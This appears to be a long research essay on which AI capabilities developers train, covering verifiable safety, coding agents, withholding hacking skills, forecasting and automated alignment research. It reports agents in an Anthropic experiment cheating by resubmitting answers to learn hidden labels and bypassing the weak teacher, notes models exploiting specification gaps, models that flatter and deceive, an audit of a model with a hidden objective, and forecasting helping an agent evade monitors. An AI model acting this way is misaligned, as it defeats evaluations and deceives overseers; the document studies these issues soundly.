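Some researchers want to extend such proofs from programs to the actions of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

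The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to build and test such a system. Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. Engineers would model the grid and specify limits on voltage and on the load each line may carry. The AI could use any method to find a cheaper schedule, but a separate gatekeeper would allow the schedule only with a proof that it stays within the limits. If no proof arrived in time, a simpler controller would take over.

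Nobody has to understand the neural network, because the proof is about the schedule. Requiring a proof is stricter than Bengio's proposed guardrail, which only estimates the chance of harm. But the guarantee covers only the grid as the engineers modelled it. If they left out the possibility that a heatwave makes the lines sag into trees, there could still be a blackout despite a valid proof.

A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In training, a model will find such gaps if exploiting them is the easiest way to earn the reward.

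Even mathematicians have trouble with this. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the prize only because of a controversial loophole. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since announced a stronger solution. When Leech and colleagues examined OpenAI's October collection, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The gap is smaller for the matrix result. Its Lean version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows, but Maier explains that this makes almost no difference to the exponent.

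Mathematicians can usually close these gaps, because the statement is short even when the proof is very long. Human goals are much harder to state. A hospital could specify that a system never orders more than a set dose of a drug. But it would struggle to specify that the system treats patients with respect or never misleads a doctor, because people disagree about what those words require and apply them differently from case to case.

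Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a grid controller doesn't need a theory of human values, only limits on a few physical quantities. That is a good argument for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings, but a much weaker one for a general assistant, where some of the worst harms would come from what it persuades people to believe or do. Somebody still has to decide what the specification should include. No program can grade that decision, so the training that made models good at proofs probably helps much less with it.

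## Coding first: how customers set the order

A skill is easier to train when its results can be checked automatically, but a company also needs a reason to pay for the training. AI developers have pursued programming harder than any other skill, especially through coding agents, which write, run and fix software over many steps with little supervision.

### From side project to leading product

Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's best-known coding product, began as a side project by Boris Cherny. Engineers adopted it so eagerly that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it. Anthropic released a preview to customers in February 2025.

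A year later, Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $2.5 billion, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). It passed $14 billion by June 2026, then grew slowly while OpenAI's rival, Codex, caught up in popularity.

| 2026 | Claude Code, annualised revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | about $2.5 billion | under 1 million |
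| June | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| Mid-July | $14.4 billion | 8 million |
| August | $15.1 billion | 20 million |

The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated the July and August revenue figures. The user figures from July onward include ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. By October the two OpenAI products had over 40 million weekly users between them, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

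Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus it filed before going public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion by the end of July, so Claude Code brought in roughly 22 percent. Most of the rest came from selling direct access to the models. Companies that build their own coding tools on Claude also pay for this access, so coding accounts for more than 22 percent of revenue.

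Launch announcements had also been emphasizing coding. In early May 2025, Google released an update of Gemini 2.5 Pro and promoted it for building web apps. The same month, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 as "the world's best coding model". In August, OpenAI called GPT-5 its "strongest coding model to date". Investment in training is harder to trace because companies rarely publish it by skill. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workspaces in which agents practise. These environments cover office software as well as programming.

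### Why coding suits developers so well

Customers pay for coding, which is the simplest reason to train models to do it. By contrast, users of Anthropic's business product who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Coding also speeds up the developer's own research, much of which is writing and running programs. Anthropic's prospectus says that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus never defines a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic calls the process by which each Claude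 helps build the next "closing the loop". According to Montoro, it covers experiments, training data, automated tests, safety audits and code review.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level (The Decoder), and it is hard to believe that the company's research became almost six times as productive by the next quarter. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent gave a more cautious estimate, that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, which is still a very large gain (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.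 By September, Claude was doing 26 percent of the work of developing new models, up from almost none in February (ABC Color, *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos*, 2026).

Finally, code is easy to check, which helps companies sell agents as well as train them. A programmer who buys an agent already has a codebase and tests, so they can see within minutes whether it did the job. A manager who asks for a market analysis has no such test. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, could count successes partly by looking for passing tests and committed work.

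All three motives favour coding, so its rise alone can't show which matters most. The history helps somewhat, because Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code heavily before it was on sale and earning revenue.

The companies' move from coding to office work is better evidence that demand sets priorities. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Work in July. Reports, spreadsheets and contracts are much harder to grade than code and contribute less to AI research, but people wanted help with them. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that in June about 20 percent of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Demand can apparently make a skill a priority even when the other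 motives are weak, though it helped that the companies could adapt agents they had already trained to code.

### Skills that demand doesn't explain

Revenue alone is a poor explanation for the effort AI companies put into mathematics. Few businesses need new theorems, and the $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem is trivial to OpenAI, which earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. The main reward is prestige, which may help with recruiting and investors.

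However, mathematics is easy to grade, and Huan and colleagues found that training on it also improves programming. A company that cared only about selling coding agents might therefore train its models on mathematics. This shows that a skill can arrive early without many buyers, but not that developers will fund one that is hard to train and hard to sell, as some of the skills on MacAskill's list may be.

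Hacking is a stronger counterexample, because customers wanted the skill and developers held some of it back. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had "enticed new business customers". Yet Anthropic had left cyber tasks out of training for Claude Opus 4.8, released days earlier, and Moonshot later removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Neither company gave up much. Anthropic continued to offer the stronger hacking skills of its Mythos models to vetted partners, and Moonshot's model still solved four fifths of the company's exploit tasks. Both also kept the general programming skills that customers pay for. The companies withheld a skill despite demand, but demand seems to have limited how much they withheld.

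Public and philanthropic money pays for some tools that customers don't ask for, but on a far smaller scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in more every half day than LawZero's entire starting funds. ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is about one day of Anthropic's revenue. Such sums can pay for research, prototypes and specialised models, but not for a frontier model with a different capability profile.

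### What a developer loses by withholding a skill

A rough formula shows what the cost depends on:

revenue lost = total revenue × share that depends on the skill × share of those buyers (by spending) who leave

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Nobody has published what share of that revenue depends on exploit development, or what share of those buyers would leave for a rival that offers it, so this example assumes 4 percent and 50 percent. Withholding exploit development would then lose Anthropic $16.8 billion × 0.04 × 0.5, or about $340 million a quarter. If Anthropic instead withheld the low-level programming skills that resemble exploit development, and 40 percent of revenue depended on them, it would lose about $3.4 billion a quarter, again assuming half the buyers left.

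Losses on this scale would hurt because the company can't easily cut its costs to match. Fried (2026) explains in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many customers pay by usage without committing beyond a year, while Anthropic's contracts for computing power run for years and include minimum payments. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, an 11 percent margin. If costs stayed the same, the smaller loss would take less than a fifth of that profit and the larger one would turn it into a deficit. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few customers, with the five largest bringing in about a quarter of revenue, or 5 percent each on average.

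How quickly customers would leave is disputed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software processes that a better rival model won't dislodge it, even though a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of only six to 12 months. If so, a two-month gap, like the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, should drive away few customers. But in July Anthropic acted as if customers might leave quickly. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users of its agents, Anthropic extended a discount on Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by half.

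Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Anthropic said it had tried to limit, or had not trained, the cyber skills of these three models, but Mowshowitz doesn't connect that to customers' dislike of them. He also mentions problems with Fable's data-retention rules, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Users who disliked Opus 5 for everyday programming probably weren't reacting to how well it could exploit Firefox.

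Developers would lose the most by withholding AI research skill, which is the skill MacAskill most wants to limit. They would lose the help of their own models as well as some customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop by having its models develop their successors. A company could keep the skill for its own staff and sell a version without it, but the fast internal progress that worries MacAskill would then continue.

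### When withholding is cheap

Some dangerous skills have hardly any legitimate buyers. A bank that uses Claude to write software has no use for pathogen design, so a developer can filter out that knowledge and lose almost no revenue, as long as it keeps ordinary biology and medicine. The main drawbacks are the expense of filtering and objections from a small number of specialists.

Vetted access reduces the cost when more people need the skill. If four in five of the buyers who would have left over exploit development could get it through a programme like Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the loss in the earlier example would fall from $340 million to under $70 million a quarter. The developer would need a model that has the skill, so it must either train a second model or confine the skill to a removable module, as GRAM does. A company that publishes its weights has a harder choice,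 because it can't limit the skill to vetted users and its users can switch to a rival's model for free.

Some of the lost revenue would come from people the developer doesn't want as customers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from use that broke its rules, which works out at roughly $1.7 to 2.3 billion. Fried reports that outside experts think much of this is distillation by other developers, so the share from hacking may be small. Still, forbidden uses can be quite profitable for a developer until it detects them.

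### Procurement, prizes and regulation

Large buyers could change these incentives by demanding a different mix of capabilities. Inter Capital says that customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare check a supplier's governance and the explainability of its models before buying, and that this has helped Anthropic. These checks reward reliability and careful management, but there is no sign that they have led any developer to withhold a dangerous skill. The most prominent government buyer, the US Department of War, has pushed the other way. Its legal fight with Anthropic, which Nolan lists among the risks in the prospectus, arose from the company's limits on military uses of Claude.

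Prizes have had a clearer effect on what people build with models than on the models themselves. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge built their repair systems largely around existing commercial language models. The advance market commitments that MacAskill proposes could influence training more directly, because they would pay for a finished ability. No government appears to have made one for an AI skill.

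Regulation so far mostly governs how developers manage risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves them free to choose which skills to train. China's draft restrictions on hacking tools come closer to regulating skills, but they appeared too late to have prompted the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training unless Moonshot knew about them in advance.

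A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, since customers couldn't get the skill from a rival either. Anthropic seems to want such a rule for the overall pace of development. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

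## Training models to forecast

Forecasting is first on MacAskill's list of skills to encourage. It is easier to grade than the others because forecasts can be checked against what eventually happens, without anyone judging how wise the advice sounds. If a health ministry learned in January that a new flu strain had a 30 percent chance of overwhelming hospitals by spring, it could order vaccines and postpone operations in time. A finance ministry could use forecasts to compare the likely unemployment rate under two budgets.

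AI could also answer far more questions than people can. The company Mantic estimates that the major prediction markets, where people bet on events, cover about 1,000 interesting global issues, and that many times that number of forecasts would be useful (Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026)).

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

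Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.24 on average, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 70 percent. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, also rewards honest forecasts but penalizes confident mistakes more.

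Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. But in a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That person also averages a good Brier score, 0.09, because most days are dry. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

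### How a forecasting system works

Most systems put a general model inside a program that gathers news. The forecasting website Metaculus runs simple ones as a baseline. The model receives news summaries and a standard prompt with instructions to write down the time left until the question resolves, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before giving a probability. Cassi AI's more complex system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

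Combining forecasts helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose two runs give 50 and 90 percent to an event that happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, but the average forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. Adding weak forecasters can still make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots in Metaculus' summer 2026 contest did far worse than a team of the best ten.

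Developers can also train the model itself by reinforcement learning, scoring its forecasts against real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model makes four forecasts of each event. Once the outcome is known, a program computes each forecast's log score and subtracts the group's average. If the forecasts were 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent and the event happened, the results would be +0.48, +0.23, −0.10 and −0.61, and training would favour the reasoning behind the first two. A forecasting question gives some training signal whenever the probabilities differ, whereas a mathematics problem gives none when every answer is wrong.

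The signal is very noisy, though. When an event's true chance is 60 percent, an overconfident forecast of 70 percent scores better than a forecast of 60 percent whenever the event happens, which is 60 percent of the time. The 60 percent forecast reliably scores better only when averaged over many questions.

Developers therefore need many questions, and some have models write them from news reports. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on such questions made the model worse, while training on carefully selected ones made it better. The researchers' own summary, *OpenForecaster*, reports that the improved calibration carried over to ordinary factual questions. The model's forecasts for 2025 to 2028 were also more logically consistent overall, but one kind of inconsistency, in which the probabilities given to an event and its opposite don't add up to 100 percent, grew by 46 percent.

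Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained their model to search for evidence. It researched more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and was rewarded according to the Brier score of its forecasts. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

### Keeping the answer out of the test

A model can look good at forecasting if it has already seen the outcome. This problem, called leakage, can come from training data or from search results. A model that finished training in June may have read who won an election in March. A search may also return an article dated January that its publisher updated in April, after the election.

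The safest test asks only about events that haven't happened yet, as *ForecastBench* (2024) and the Metaculus contests do. But waiting for the outcomes is an even bigger problem for training than for testing. Developers avoid the wait by using past events that happened after the model's training data ends. They must then keep later information out of the model's searches, which *Curating the Future* does with a fixed archive of news articles. For one comparison, *AlphaBet* (2026) also splits questions by date, training on those that resolved by February 2026 and using those from March to choose between versions of the model.

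The start-up Epochal, which three co-founders of xAI launched in November 2026, sells a more ambitious tool. It shows agents the web as it was at any moment in the past 30 years and sets their computer's clock to match. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Epochal ran agents on 347 live questions and replayed them weeks later. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that little information from after the chosen date leaks through the archive. But the archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so an agent that already knows about the 2008 financial crisis can't fairly forecast it from the web pages of 2007.

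### From guessing to parity with professionals

In a 2023 study, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who always said 50 percent, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In 2024, Halawi and colleagues came close to the accuracy of a human crowd by combining news retrieval with structured reasoning. On the first ForecastBench questions, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't.

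In late 2025, Alur, Stadie and colleagues reported in *AIA Forecaster* that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its forecasts were less accurate than prices on heavily traded prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Systems that see a market's price can also score well by making forecasts close to it.

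Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. Each season, ten professionals and the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Each team's score is based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
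| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means, for example, that the bots gave a 57 percent chance to something that happened, while the professionals gave it 70 percent. A score of −0.26 is a statistical tie, though the contest is too small to rule out a modest lead for either side. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

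In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, although he works with an AI forecasting company.

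### Deliberate training or general progress?

General progress in AI models explains much of the early improvement in their forecasting. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful systems in forecasting contests had used off-the-shelf models that, as far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained to forecast. Metaculus' own simple bots came first in early 2025 using OpenAI's o1 and second the next season using o3.

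By spring 2026, none of these simple bots reached the top ten. With the same prompt, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and o3 scored 8.5, so using a newer model alone improved the score little. A Metaculus survey of bot makers found that once everybody used a leading model, the program around it mattered much more. So specialists who built better programs probably deserve a good share of the credit for closing the gap with professionals.

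Small models deliberately trained to forecast have caught up with much larger ones. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to match or beat o1. Afifi and colleagues' model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5 at about a twentieth of the cost, scoring 0.254 to its 0.256 on their version of the Brier score. In November 2026, Mantic reported that a small model it had trained was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting and cost a fifteenth as much.

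These small models are presumably far behind the large ones at programming and mathematics, so their forecasting is much better than their general ability would predict. Training should have to produce a gap like this before we say it has brought a skill forward. So far, though, most of the small models only match the best general models. Deliberate training has mainly made good forecasts cheaper, and it is less clear that it has made them arrive earlier. It could do more if the largest developers applied it to their best models. xAI and Google DeepMind have both entered systems in ForecastBench, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't describe how the companies built them.

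Forecasting may need less public support than other skills on MacAskill's list because investors already fund it. One of Epochal's founders, for example, put in $100 million of his own money.

### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

There is little public evidence that governments act on AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes forecasts and reasoning from three companies' AI systems beside experts' forecasts (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026)). Officials can read these forecasts, but that doesn't show that any have changed a decision because of them.

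Policy choices also require conditional forecasts, which are harder to check. In a demonstration, Mantic made 100,000 forecasts about large American companies in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios. It made each forecast twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't, so only one of the two can ever be scored. A conditional forecast can also mislead someone who reads it as the effect of a policy. Towns with flood walls may well have more floods than towns without them, because towns build the walls where the risk is high.

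Rare events are a more serious weakness, since they include most catastrophes. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting this year and a model says 1 in 100. On average, this tenfold error worsens its Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. That difference is too small to detect in a contest with a few hundred questions, and training on the Brier score would barely correct the error, yet the error could determine whether a government pays for a stockpile.

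Distant events pose a similar problem because feedback comes too slowly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) adds that habits that work over weeks may fail over decades. One such habit is expecting things to change slowly, and Metaculus tells its bots to do this in its standard prompt. In one *AlphaBet* question set, the median forecast horizon in training was only eight days. A model that does well on such questions may still forecast the next 20 years poorly.

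Forecasts can also change what they predict. A comment on Astral Codex Ten uses the example of colds, whose future frequency depends on whether people adopt nasal sprays and better ventilation, which may depend on the forecasts. A useful warning may even score badly. If a model gives hospitals a 60 percent chance of overflowing and the health ministry heeds the warning and prevents the overflow, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent. Training on many such outcomes would teach the model to warn less.

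### Who else would use the skill

Traders are the most obvious other users. A system whose forecasts contain information that market prices don't, as Bridgewater's did, can make money for whoever has it, which gives them a reason to keep the best forecasts private. This is fairly harmless, and trading on a forecast moves the price toward it, so the public still gets some of the information.

Military use is harder to judge. Military planners could use a forecasting model to estimate how an enemy would respond to a blockade. Accurate estimates might prevent wars that begin because both sides expect to win, but they could also help an aggressor see when an attack would succeed. If both sides had equally good forecasts, the first effect would probably matter more, so wide access looks safer here than it does for hacking.

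Metaculus describes forecasting as a key skill for planning, which is why it could make a misaligned AI system more dangerous. An agent trying to evade its monitors would benefit from accurately predicting which actions they would notice and how its developer would respond. Small models trained only to forecast add little to this risk if they just report probabilities to people. But if a developer gave its most capable agent the same training, that agent would also get better at planning.

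## Building models that are good at alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some safety researchers want models to become good at it sooner because AI already does a growing share of the research that produces new AI. They argue that if AI soon does most of that research, models should be good at making AI safe before they are good at making it more powerful.

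It may not be enough for a skill to help alignment more than it helps other research. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need six years to learn how to align a very powerful AI, and companies need four years to build one. Alignment will be ready in time only if

speed-up of alignment research ÷ speed-up of other AI research > 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

A model that doubled the speed of alignment research and changed nothing else would cut the six years to three, which would be soon enough. If the same model also made other AI research 1.5 times as fast, the powerful AI would arrive after two years and eight months, and the alignment research would finish four months too late.

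### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's own research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

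凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records and internal messages for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August. More than 90 percent was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

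A model that rates its own contribution may have the same blind spots as the model that did the work. But outsiders have also examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which contributed mostly by helping human researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

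### The dispute over accelerating alignment skills

Safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that an AI must be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions before people can hand alignment research over to it. They think a handover is safer with a less capable model, so they would speed up the skills needed for the handover while raising general ability as little as possible. AI safety writer Wei Dai wants models with better strategic judgement, which could help people arrange a pause in AI development, while others would start with philosophy.

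Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research. Current models reason poorly about vague concepts, judge evidence badly and are unreliable on questions with no answer key. Fixing these problems will probably speed up AI research in general. Even a technique that works only on philosophy might inspire a similar one for designing new AI systems. Asking models to "think step by step" once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

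Faster AI progress would also hurt safety efforts that AI can't speed up much. In the earlier example, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would be ready in time if powerful AI were four years away, but not if it were two years and eight months away. An AI that is good at lobbying for a pause wouldn't solve this, since the companies would have better models to use in lobbying against a pause.

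The critics also doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents people from handing alignment research over to models. Models still flatter users, deceive them and break their developers' rules, so people couldn't trust their alignment research even if they were very good at it. The critics therefore think working on alignment directly is at least as useful as improving these skills. They conclude that speeding up the skills isn't worth the risk, though they don't claim it is certain to do harm. They prefer work with fewer side effects, such as studying what models learn in mid-training or stopping them from recognising safety tests. They want anyone who tries to speed up alignment skills to invite public criticism and decide in advance how to handle dangerous findings.

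Supporters of acceleration have several replies:

- Companies already spend so much on AI research skills that a small group working on philosophy would add little to them.
- A model that reasoned as well as a human philosopher probably wouldn't invent a better neural network, because that depends on narrower machine-learning skills.
- Moral philosophy differs from research that ends in a testable prediction, so progress in one need not carry over to the other.
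- Ordinary improvements have already made models more useful for experimental alignment work, even though the models are imperfectly aligned.

One supporter compares philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A speaker could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them any better at it in English. The equivalent for philosophy might be to record philosophers' discussions and train models on the transcripts. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a language is mostly facts and conventions, which are easier to separate from general ability than reasoning is.

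The first reply resembles an older argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also made chatbots more useful. Paul Christiano, one of its pioneers, argued that others would have adopted it anyway. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects that markets become efficient only through the effort of well-informed people, so a safety researcher's work may make an advance arrive sooner than it otherwise would. This objection is weaker now that companies spend billions on AI research skills, but it may still apply to conceptual reasoning, which companies have neglected.

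The critics say they would reconsider if somebody showed that developers can speed up a narrow skill with a method that doesn't work equally well for other skills. The small forecasting models nearly meet this condition, since they forecast far better than one would expect from their general ability. But their training method relies on known outcomes, which conceptual alignment work doesn't have.

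### From Superalignment to automated researchers

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it with large amounts of computing power to align much stronger systems. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

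The team's first major experiment concerned a future in which people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people, labelling examples with some mistakes, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. Although the weak model was about as good as GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, joined Anthropic.

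In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could audit a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that combined many investigations found it in 42 percent. Three of four human teams had succeeded in an earlier version of the exercise, though they had up to three days.

Leike and his colleagues at Anthropic then gave the Superalignment team's problem to AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The measure was

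performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible student's score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible student is the strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible student scores 80 percent, a student that scores 64.6 percent has recovered 0.23 of the gap between them.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

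The comparison favours the agents, which worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test. Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the team applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's normal training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

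The agents also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. An agent could learn a hidden label by changing one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed the weak teacher. The team caught and disqualified these entries.

A second experiment used AI agents to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Their methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure, without lowering the general abilities that the team measured. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7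 times larger.

For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20 percent. But Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so at least one human proposal was much better than the human average. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

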